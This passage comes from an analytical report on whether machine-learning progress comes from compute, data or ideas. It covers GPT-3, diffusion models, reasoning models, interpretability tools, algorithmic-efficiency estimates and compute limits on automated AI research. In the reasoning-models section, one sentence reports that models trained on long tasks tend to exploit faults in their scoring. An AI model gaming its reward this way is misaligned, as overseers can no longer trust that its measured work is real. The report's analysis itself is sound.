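Brown and colleagues had some reason to expect this result. GPT-2 had already shown a weak version of the ability, answering 4 per cent of a set of factual questions correctly. GPT-3 later reached 30 per cent on the same set when given examples. Before describing the experiment, they wrote that larger models might plausibly get much better at learning from their input. GPT-3 was therefore a test of a hypothesis, as the search for the omega-minus particle was. Dyson's definition doesn't require surprise, but GPT-3 looks less like Galileo's discovery of Jupiter's moons than the size of the instrument suggests.

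The power laws were not new either. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) lists measurements from 1993 and 2017. Seeing that loss falls smoothly with more data did not require a supercomputer. Experiments on large machines added evidence that the curve continues far beyond the range of the earlier studies, and that few-shot learning appears as scale increases.

A better objection is that spending so much on one network required a belief in scale that many experts rejected. Brown and colleagues cite researchers who had argued that adding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". Several companies had enough chips, but OpenAI tried first because it held that belief. Mayor and Queloz similarly discovered a planet with equipment that others could have matched. On balance the tool mattered more, because nobody could have trained such a network on AlexNet's GPUs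 in 2012, whatever they believed, and once large clusters existed, several groups were likely to try bigger models within a few years.

### Diffusion models

Image generation gives the best example of an idea-driven advance. From 2014 the leading method trained two networks against each other, one to produce images and the other to distinguish them from real ones. It could work very well, but training often failed. In 2015 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed an alternative, the *diffusion model*, in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*. They took the idea from statistical physics, which describes how a drop of ink spreads through water until no trace of its shape remains. It is hopeless to try to reverse the whole process at once, but reversing one very small step is manageable.

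For a picture, the ink's spreading becomes the gradual addition of random noise:

noisy image = √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise

The number a starts near 1 and falls towards 0. At a = 0.64, the mixture is 0.8 times the image plus 0.6 times the noise. A network learns to remove a little of the noise. It makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and repeating this step many times.

Early results from diffusion models were much worse than those of the rival method until around 2020, when Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel published *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. They tested their model on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs from 2009. The usual score, FID, compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. Their model scored 3.17, close to the best of its rivals.

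Training took 10.6 hours on a device that they considered comparable to eight V100 GPUs. If the equipment of 2015 was ten times slower, the same run would have taken four and a half days, which many laboratories could have managed. The photographs were six years old in 2015. So neither chips nor data held the method back.

Ho and colleagues' own comparisons indicate what made the method competitive. With the loss that the theory recommends, a network that predicted the noise scored 13.51. A simplified loss, which gives more weight to the very noisy images, improved the score to 3.17 with the same kind of network. The change takes a line or two of code. Judged by timing, this is the clearest idea-driven case in recent machine learning. The method came from physics, but it became competitive through trial and error, with a change that departed from the theory and that Ho and colleagues kept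 because it made better pictures.

Diffusion fits Dyson's definition of an idea-driven revolution less well, because it explained little that was already known. Ho and colleagues did connect two lines of work by showing that their training method was closely related to an existing one for estimating which small changes would make an image more probable, but this is a modest result compared with the oxygen theory or relativity.

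The verdict also depends on whether we date the method or its public success. Most people noticed diffusion models in 2022, when programs such as Stable Diffusion began to make pictures from written descriptions. These programs needed billions of captioned images from the web, and training Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 hours of GPU time. Tools were therefore among the last ingredients to arrive for the public success, but not for the method itself.

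### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics examination for strong American high-school students, it solved 74 per cent of the problems with one attempt at each, while OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12 per cent. OpenAI released few details, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar model, R1, and described its training.

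The method is *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries things and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. DeepSeek used problems whose answers a computer can check, such as sums with a known result and programs that have to pass tests. For each problem the model wrote a group of answers, and the training compared them with each other:

advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward of the group) ÷ spread of the rewards

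If 4 of 16 answers are right and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives right answers an advantage of 1.7, which makes them more likely, and wrong answers an advantage of −0.6, which makes them less likely. An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned from such rewards alone, with no human examples of reasoning. Its score on the AIME rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

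| Ingredient | Kind | Available from |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for neural networks from a final reward | Idea | 1992 at the latest |
| Thousands of checkable problems in school and contest mathematics | Tool | 2021 |
| Prompting a model to reason step by step | Idea | 2022 |
| Training a model on its own successful reasoning | Idea | 2022 |
| Comparing answers within a group | Idea | Early 2024 |
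| DeepSeek's base model, V3 | Tool | December 2024 |

The supply of problems was probably not the obstacle. DeepSeek used roughly 26,000 mathematics problems, and a public collection from 2021 already had 12,500.

The strength of the *base model*, the network before reinforcement learning, mattered much more. DeepSeek reported that it had first tried models with 7 and 16 billion parameters and got no meaningful improvement on the AIME. The formula suggests why. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all have the same reward and the model learns nothing. When a model has a chance p of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is

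1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

If a model has a 15 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is 93 per cent. If the chance per attempt is 0.1 per cent, that falls to 1.6 per cent. Reinforcement learning therefore gives a weak model almost no signal on hard problems, however good the method is. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues found that base models given hundreds of attempts often solved at least as many problems as their reasoning versions. Much of the ability seems to have been in the base models already, and reinforcement learning made it reliable.

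Base models also took a lot of computing to train. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 100,000 hours of GPU time, less than 4 per cent of what DeepSeek had used to train its base model, V3. All this makes reasoning models look like a consequence of scaling.

However, only DeepSeek had to wait for V3. GPT-4 had been available since March 2023, and a base model that strong could probably solve enough problems to learn from, at least on easier examinations. If so, OpenAI and others spent a year or more working out how to keep the training stable and which rewards a model couldn't exploit. In the meantime, researchers had tried more elaborate schemes, such as scoring every step of an argument, which DeepSeek abandoned after running into difficulties. It is most likely that base models weren't strong enough until around 2023, and that the rest of the delay came from learning how to train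 them to reason.

Reasoning models also produced results that needed explaining. Although researchers did not instruct R1-Zero to write longer answers, its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, and it began to recheck its work. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more computation per answer. As with the first scaling laws, researchers measured these relationships before they could derive them from theory.

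Since then, the supply of problems has become more important. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing full proofs, which are harder to check automatically than numerical answers. As of late 2026, the leading companies also use reinforcement learning to train models for long tasks such as writing software and operating a computer. These tasks require a realistic setting and a reliable way to score the outcome, and models tend to exploit faults in the scoring. Strong base models are now common and the basic method is public, so a lack of good checks is more likely to limit progress than it was in 2024. Such checks are tools in the same sense as ImageNet, though models can help to make them.

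### A microscope for neural networks

All these networks are hard to understand because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody chose. *Interpretability* research tries to find out what the numbers do. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) compared its methods to the microscope, which revealed cells and so created a new kind of biology. This comparison applies Dyson's view of science to machine learning. OpenAI also published Microscope, a collection of pictures of the units in nine vision networks.

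Olah and colleagues studied individual units, called neurons, in an image-recognition network and found that some respond to curves at a particular angle. To check this, the researchers generated images that made a unit respond as strongly as possible, rotated real photographs until it stopped responding, and traced the connections that fed it. They also built a curve detector by setting the weights by hand, and it behaved much like the original. The philosopher Ian Hacking gave similar reasons for trusting microscopes: different kinds of microscope show the same structures, and people can manipulate what they see.

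The most important finding was an obstacle, a neuron that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues suspected that networks represent more *features*, or recognisable properties of the input, than they have neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. They called this *superposition*. It can work because a space with many dimensions contains a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other. Two random directions in d dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/d, so in 1,000 dimensions features interfere with each other only slightly.

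This idea then determined the design of the next instrument. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites the activity of a layer as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very long list. Its training minimises

error in reconstructing the activity + penalty × total strength of the directions used

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into thousands of features that were easier to interpret than the neurons. In 2024 they extracted up to 34 million features from the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model produced statements that it was the bridge.

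Bachelard would have called the sparse autoencoder a reified theorem, because it finds sparse features partly by assuming that they exist. It also does worse than a good microscope on Hacking's test of agreement. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same network and data, changing only the random starting values, and in one large example only about 30 per cent of the features matched. Turning a feature up shows that it affects the model, but not that it is one of the model's natural parts.

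The newest instrument works differently. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026. It measures how a small change in a network's activity at one layer would change its final layer, now or later in the text, and averages this over a thousand texts:

J = average of (change in final layer ÷ change in this layer)

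The lens multiplies a layer's activity by J and converts the result into scores for words, producing a list of words that the activity makes the model more likely to use. When asked to count to five while introspecting deeply, a Claude model only counted, but the lens also showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer.

The researchers selected these representations only because the model could put them into words, and report their surprise that it also reasons with them. When they suppressed the representations, the model still spoke fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. That is a new fact about language models, and suppressing the representations gives stronger evidence for it than the word lists alone. *J-Space* (2026) notes that Anthropic had already traced hidden steps of reasoning in an earlier model, so the new claim is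 that much of this reasoning uses a common format.

But neuroscientists had already proposed that people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once, in a *global workspace*. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* says that a version of this theory inspired much of the work. Two of the neuroscientists who developed that version, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the report was still changing in response to their questions when they wrote their comments. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the network differs from the brain, for example in having no recurrent loops within a single pass. They also warn that the lens detects only concepts that correspond to a single token. The study applied an existing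 theory to a new object, which is closer to Lavoisier's use of Priestley's gas than to Galileo's first look at Jupiter.

Superposition has a better claim to have produced new theory. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used it to explain why larger models have lower loss in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. If a network represents far more features than it has dimensions, the interference between them is inversely proportional to the network's width, so doubling the width should halve that part of the loss, almost regardless of how common each feature is. They found strong superposition in four families of public models, with losses that matched the prediction. An observation made with the microscope may therefore explain a law that other researchers measured with large computers.

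It hasn't forced anyone to accept that explanation, though. Many theorists still derive the scaling laws from power laws in the data, such as the way a few words are very common and most are rare. Liu and Gore say their evidence on width and depth, which comes from one family of models, is less conclusive than their evidence on training time. Nor has interpretability yet changed how most engineers design networks. Biology was also slow at this stage. Robert Hooke described cells in 1665, but Theodor Schwann didn't publish his cell theory until 1839. Olah and colleagues point out that one of Schwann's three claims, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

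## How much of machine-learning progress comes from compute, data and algorithms

Some of the advances from AlexNet to reasoning models depended on tools, and others on ideas. Several researchers have nonetheless argued that one ingredient matters most in the long run, though they disagree about whether it is compute, data or ideas. Others have tried to measure how much each contributes.

### The bitter lesson

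The best-known argument for compute is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton starts from the premise that the price of computation has fallen exponentially for decades. Researchers tend to plan each project as if their computers will never get faster, so they try to improve programs by building in what people know about the task. This helps at first, but it makes the program more complicated and less able to use extra computation, so progress levels off. Eventually a more general method that can use far more computation overtakes it. Sutton thinks two methods seem to keep improving as computers do: search, in which a program tries out many possibilities, and learning.

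He gives four examples. In 1997 a computer beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov mainly by searching huge numbers of positions, which dismayed researchers who had spent years encoding human understanding of the game. Go followed about twenty years later, with programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical models beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors.

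Sutton chose these examples, and general methods came out ahead in all of them, so we can't tell from them how often such methods fail. Ideas also matter in his lesson, because search and learning are themselves ideas, and they win out as computers improve because they can use the extra computation. Many other programs would gain little from a computer a thousand times as fast.

Within about a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that people were still building in knowledge, only in different places. People designed convolutional networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture. They also choose each network's layout and collect and label its examples. Even then, the networks lack abilities that people have. One that Brooks mentions mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, an error that nobody who knows stop signs are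 red would make. He concluded that a fair comparison has to count everything each approach uses, including human ingenuity and electricity.

Later work on images partly supports both men. In 2020 researchers at Google trained transformers without convolutional layers to classify photographs. With ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, the transformers did worse than comparable convolutional networks, but with about 300 million they did slightly better. The knowledge built into convolutional layers had become unnecessary, as Sutton would expect, but only for people who could get hundreds of times as many photographs.

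Brooks also objected that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, was slowing down. Yet *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure showing that the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. Doubling every two years would give only 1.4-fold growth a year. Much of the difference came from companies buying more chips and running them for longer. Compute did keep growing, as Sutton expected, but largely because of spending, which his argument leaves out.

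### Datasets or ideas

AI researcher Jack Morris makes the case for data in the 2025 Freethink essay *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*. He argues that four breakthroughs each let researchers train models on a new source of data at scale. AlexNet used ImageNet, and transformers used the text of the web. Chatbots used human feedback, where people judge a model's answers and the model is trained to favour the kind they prefer. Reasoning models used programs that check answers. Morris traces the underlying methods to the 1990s or earlier.

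He also argues that if nobody had invented the transformer, researchers would have found some other network that could learn from the web. As evidence, he cites a group that spent about a year adjusting a rival design until it performed about as well as a transformer trained on the same data. James Betker of OpenAI had already written, in a post that Willison (2024) quotes, that in his experience almost any large enough network gives the same result if it trains on the same dataset for long enough.

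The condition "for long enough" matters because a worse design can take years to catch up. If one design needs a hundred times as much compute as another to reach the same result, and compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, the worse design gets there more than three years later. Morris's account also has a problem with timing. He writes that transformers "unlocked" the web, but the web had been full of text for about two decades by then. So on his own account, the data was available before there was a method that could use it.

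Ilya Sutskever, who helped to build AlexNet, thinks progress is again limited by ideas. In a November 2025 interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was returning to research, "just with big computers". He said companies had all pursued scaling because it was a low-risk way to spend money, but the supply of training text is finite and models still generalise much worse than people do. He added that people in the 1990s had good ideas but lacked the computers to prove them, and that there are now more companies than ideas. The Decoder (2025) reports that he later clarified that scaling will keep bringing improvements, but "something important" will still be missing.

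Sutskever pointed out that AlexNet needed only two GPUs and that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that the transformer became famous only after people had tested it with more and more compute, and asked how Sutskever would recognise the next transformer among fifty candidates. Sutskever replied that his company had enough compute to convince itself and others. He had an interest in giving that answer, since the company had raised $3 billion, while public estimates that Patel mentioned put OpenAI's spending on experiments alone at $5–6 billion a year.

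### Effective compute

Examples can't settle how much each ingredient contributes, so researchers have tried to put compute and algorithms on one scale:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Efficiency is 1 in the year the comparison starts. If better methods reach the same performance with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled, and a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP with the new methods matches one of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old methods.

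Because the two factors multiply, their logarithms add, which gives each a share of the growth:

algorithms' share = log(efficiency growth) ÷ (log(compute growth) + log(efficiency growth))

If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold, and the algorithms' share of that growth is log 3 ÷ log 15, or 41 per cent. If efficiency grows sixfold instead, the share is log 6 ÷ log 30, or 53 per cent.

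Researchers can estimate compute from the number of chips and the length of a training run, but they usually can't observe efficiency, so they infer it from the improvement left over after accounting for compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that extra workers and machines don't explain. A residual includes everything that nobody measured separately. Better training text, for example, usually counts as algorithmic progress, although this report counts datasets as tools.

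### Why the estimates differ

Katja Grace (2013) compared how much algorithms and hardware had contributed to progress before deep learning in chess, Go, physics simulation and other areas. She found that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much as hardware, but warned that her figures were probably optimistic because people tend to measure problems on which progress is fast. Hernandez and Brown (2020), who cite her results in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019.

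Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared how well hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. They concluded that the compute needed for a given performance had halved every eight months, falling about 22,000-fold in total. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) made the most ambitious estimate since then in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Gundlach and colleagues instead ran small experiments and extrapolated from them.

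| Estimate | Basis | Efficiency gain per year | Algorithms' share if compute grows 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | 25% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times | 39% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Scores on 38 benchmarks | 6 times (range 1–50) | 53% (range 0–71%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Extrapolated experiments, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times | 32% |

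The 2025 estimate needed a new scale, because models soon get nearly everything right on most benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted a capability score for each of 179 models and a difficulty score for each benchmark, so that a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty gets about half the marks. They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

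Here k is the capability that extra compute buys, and b reflects the quality of the methods and data. To find k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models of one generation share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so

efficiency gain per year = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

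This explains most of the wide range. Because k divides an exponent, a small change in k has a large effect. If b rises by 0.3 a year, a k of 0.20, as for Llama 2, gives a gain of 4.5 times a year, while a k of 0.12, as for Llama 3.1, gives 12 times. Changing k also changes the estimate of b, so the full calculation gives 4 times for Llama 2 and 20 times for Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 is so different. They also got a central estimate of 9 times by following the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones.

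The estimates also measure different kinds of progress, so both could be right. The 2024 figure stops in 2023 and covers only text prediction. The 2025 figure also includes gains from reasoning models.

Better methods and bigger budgets also tend to arrive together, so a statistical comparison of published models can overstate the effect of one and understate the effect of the other. Parker Whitfill (2025) argued that correcting for this might cut the 2024 estimate by about a factor of ten. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says relaxing other assumptions could also change some estimates by close to a factor of ten.

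Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three estimates of about 3 to 4× a year that seem to confirm each other. Two concern the cost of training, but the third concerns the cost of running a finished model, which fell mostly because of distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one).

The newest evidence separates data from the rest of the residual. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) compared publicly known training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, at a fairly small scale, and found that better data accounted for most of the gain. The oldest dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. One of the newest drew on the whole web and selected pages with a classifier trained to predict which ones would improve a model.

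Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. Their comparison starts in 2019, when developers already used transformers, so it leaves out the largest change in network design. A small experiment may also miss improvements that matter mainly in large models. Other evidence suggests that data played a smaller role. Gundlach and colleagues report a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, although the makers of a newer dataset claimed a tenfold gain. Using a classifier to choose pages is also an idea, so gains from data don't come only from tools.

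### Gains that appear only at large scale

Multiplying compute by efficiency makes sense only if a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. In 2025 Sanderson and colleagues proposed separating *compute-independent* advances, which help about equally at every scale, from *compute-dependent* ones, which help more in larger runs. They classified the transformer as compute-dependent.

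Gundlach and colleagues tested this. They first put older components back into a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch to the transformer, gave a predicted total improvement of 21.7 times. The measured total was 7.9 times because the improvements overlapped, and both figures are far below 22,000.

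They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the standard recurrent networks before 2017, at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. After subtracting a loss of 1.9 that no model could avoid, they fitted

remaining loss = constant ÷ compute^α

The exponent α was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. If an LSTM trains with compute C, the factor by which a transformer can cut that compute grows as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28. Ten times the compute therefore nearly doubles the advantage. In the experiments it was 7.9 times at one level of loss and 29 times at a lower one. The trend in compute among notable models had reached about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP by 2023, although the largest training runs used far more. Extending the curves to that budget gives the following breakdown:

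| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between network size and amount of text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | About 3,360 times | 100% |

The total is uncertain because it relies on extrapolating the curves to budgets tens of thousands of times larger than those of the experiments. Changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction gives totals of 485 and about 36,000 times. Researchers have also put much more effort into tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, so the comparison may be unfair to LSTMs. The finding that the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the measured gain is more certain than the total, because it holds throughout these tests.

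If it is right, much apparent algorithmic progress comes from using an old idea with more compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, even without later refinements, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 77 times at 2017 compute budgets to 352 times at 2023 budgets.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme version of this:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

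where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose A stays at 100 while T rises from 10 to 100. Capability rises from 10 × 10 = 100 to 100 × 100 = 10,000. The usual method divides capability by compute and finds that efficiency rose from 10 to 100. It would credit algorithms with half of the progress, although they didn't change at all. Conversely, raising A from 100 to 1,000 while T stays at 10 would achieve nothing.

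The measured rate also depends on which algorithm researchers compare against. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers with *mixture of experts*, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers.

Compute also affects which algorithms people discover. An improvement that helps only in large models may look useless in a small test, as rectified units did when Karpathy added them to the 1989 digit reader. This supports Patel's objection to Sutskever, though the transformer is a poor example of an improvement that small tests miss, since it beat its rivals in its first experiments on eight GPUs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that researchers may have found so many algorithms that suit large scales because their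 budgets were growing. With fixed budgets, they might have looked for different ones.

### What the shares can and cannot show

The shares describe how fast two quantities grew, and are useful for forecasting if both trends continue. The 53 per cent attributed to algorithms is not all due to ideas, because it includes gains from better datasets and from compute that made existing ideas more valuable. Crediting those gains to data and compute makes progress look more tool-driven than the headline figures suggest.

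Measuring training efficiency by the FLOP needed to reach a given loss also leaves out some gains from ideas. Training a model to follow instructions can make it far more useful without reducing the FLOP needed. FlashAttention organises the attention calculation to use a chip's memory better, which saves time without changing the number of operations.

The shares credited to compute, data and algorithms also don't show which of them arrived last, which is what "driven" means when it refers to timing. Changing a line or two of the loss function made diffusion models competitive, but the effect on a ten-year average would be hard to see. Compute could account for most of the growth over those ten years even if every laboratory already had enough of it to test the next important idea.

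We also can't tell from the shares what would happen if one ingredient stopped growing. Ho and colleagues calculate that with fixed compute, better algorithms would still raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, compared with the best models' actual gain of 0.55 units a year. But they assume that algorithms help equally at every scale, and note that they lack the data to test this. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that in small training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have raised efficiency only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over the same period. If new algorithms continue to depend on scale in this way, halting compute growth would also slow the progress attributed to algorithms.

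## Whether cheap ideas would leave automated research limited by its tools

If better algorithms pay off mainly when compute grows, a laboratory that suddenly had far more ideas might not progress much faster. This could soon matter for *automated research*, in which AI systems propose, run and interpret experiments with little human direction. Such systems may make ideas cheap, but each idea still needs a test. The argument that tools would then set the pace has four premises:

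1. Progress in machine learning needs experiments, because theory rarely predicts which change will improve a network.
2. Informative experiments need a lot of compute.
3. AI systems multiply ideas and research labour faster than compute grows.
4. Labour and compute replace each other poorly.

If all four are true, automated research would advance at the pace of its tools.

Laboratories spend as if experiments matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that final training runs took only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and experiments took the rest. Research labour also seems to be growing faster than compute. A chart that Willison (2026) reproduces shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. By comparison, the world's stock of AI chips grows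 only about 3.3-fold a year.

But spending on agents is a poor measure of good ideas. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that each further 1 per cent gain in speed costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that an AI agent found its first improvements cheaply but made little progress after spending a few thousand dollars. That budget covered experiments as well as the agent itself, so a shortage of chips doesn't obviously explain the plateau. The agent seems to have run out of good ideas. *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) describes this as a general pattern, in which agents either do a task more cheaply than people or can't do it at all. If the pattern lasts, good ideas will stay scarce and the argument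 won't apply. The evidence from the contest is thin, though, because the agent's results come from a single run.

### The production function

Economists use a production function to say how well labour and compute replace each other:

Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

Y is the pace of progress, K is compute, L is research labour, and a is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1. The number r determines the *elasticity of substitution*, which equals 1/(1 − r). If the elasticity is 2 and researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will use about 2 per cent more compute per researcher.

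Suppose a is 0.5 and K and L both start at 1, so that Y is also 1. Then L rises to 1,000 while compute stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and

Y = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 2

With an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5 and

Y = (0.5 + 0.5 × √1,000)² ≈ 266

A thousand times as much labour therefore doubles the pace of progress in one case and raises it 266-fold in the other.

| Elasticity | r | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
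|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 32 | None |
| 2 | 0.5 | 266 | None |

(At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1 − a).)

There is a ceiling whenever the elasticity is below 1. Near it, doubling the labour has almost no effect, but doubling the compute doubles the ceiling itself. The ceiling also depends on a, the weight given to compute. If a were two-thirds instead of a half, the ceiling in the second row would fall from 5.7 to 2.8.

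Tools could limit automated research even while it moved much faster than research does now. At 32 times the present pace, researchers would make a year's progress in under two weeks, at least until ideas became harder to find.

Compute can also slow research without capping its pace. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider an elasticity of 1 and estimate that about two-thirds of research spending goes on compute. A thousand times the labour would then raise the pace only tenfold. They also ask whether AI systems that improve AI could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. This requires each doubling of research effort to more than double the efficiency of algorithms. Several of their estimates meet this requirement when they ignore the need for compute, but including it divides every estimate by three, and none then meets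 the requirement.

### Estimates from AI laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and research compute, which implies

log(compute per employee) = elasticity × log(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

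Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, meaning that companies use about six times as much compute per employee when wages double relative to the price of compute. If that estimate is right, labour and compute can easily replace each other, and the argument that abundant ideas would leave automated research limited by its tools fails.

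However, a realistic test of a new method costs more as the largest models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore also counted the number of nearly full-size experiments that a company could afford:

experiments = research compute ÷ compute used to train the company's models

With experiments in place of raw compute, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, a thousand times the labour would add nothing without more experiments.

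So the same data support opposite answers, and the data are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This is hard to reconcile with the estimate that OpenAI put 90 per cent of its research compute into experiments that year, although the two figures may define research differently. Using the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio were constant, but if it changed, the error could distort both results. The assumption is especially damaging to the second result, because a fixed ratio means that the number of experiments never changes, so the data cannot show how companies alter that number when prices change.

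The staff counts also include people who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu report that the results held up when they varied their methods, but one way of calculating compute prices lowered the first elasticity to 0.89, which would make the inputs poor substitutes instead of good ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they both co-wrote, calls these findings inconclusive.

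That paper also takes a different approach and estimates how much a more capable model has to raise research effort for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. On the paper's rough figures, doubling research effort doubles algorithmic efficiency, which adds about 4.5 points to the index. The loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points are enough to double research effort again, which means each point has to raise effort by about 15 per cent.

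The best models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, which is 9 per cent per point over 16 points. The paper considers this self-report very likely too high. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that coding agents have at least doubled individual researchers' productivity, based on the amount of code merged. A doubling would be about 4 per cent per point. Both figures are below 15 per cent, but they are averages over a period in which the gain per point was probably rising.

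The paper therefore finds no self-sustaining acceleration yet, but it doesn't show that compute is the reason. In a METR note on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham write that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Better judgement

Even if compute is scarce, better researchers could waste less of it by choosing more promising experiments, designing them better and stopping the hopeless ones early. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes this case against sceptics who borrow elasticities of substitution from the rest of the economy. Epoch AI had cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Forethought replies that such estimates measure the effect of adding workers, not of making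 them smarter or faster. They also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while automated research could change it by many powers of ten. Over longer periods the elasticity tends to be closer to 1, perhaps because companies reorganise production around whatever is plentiful.

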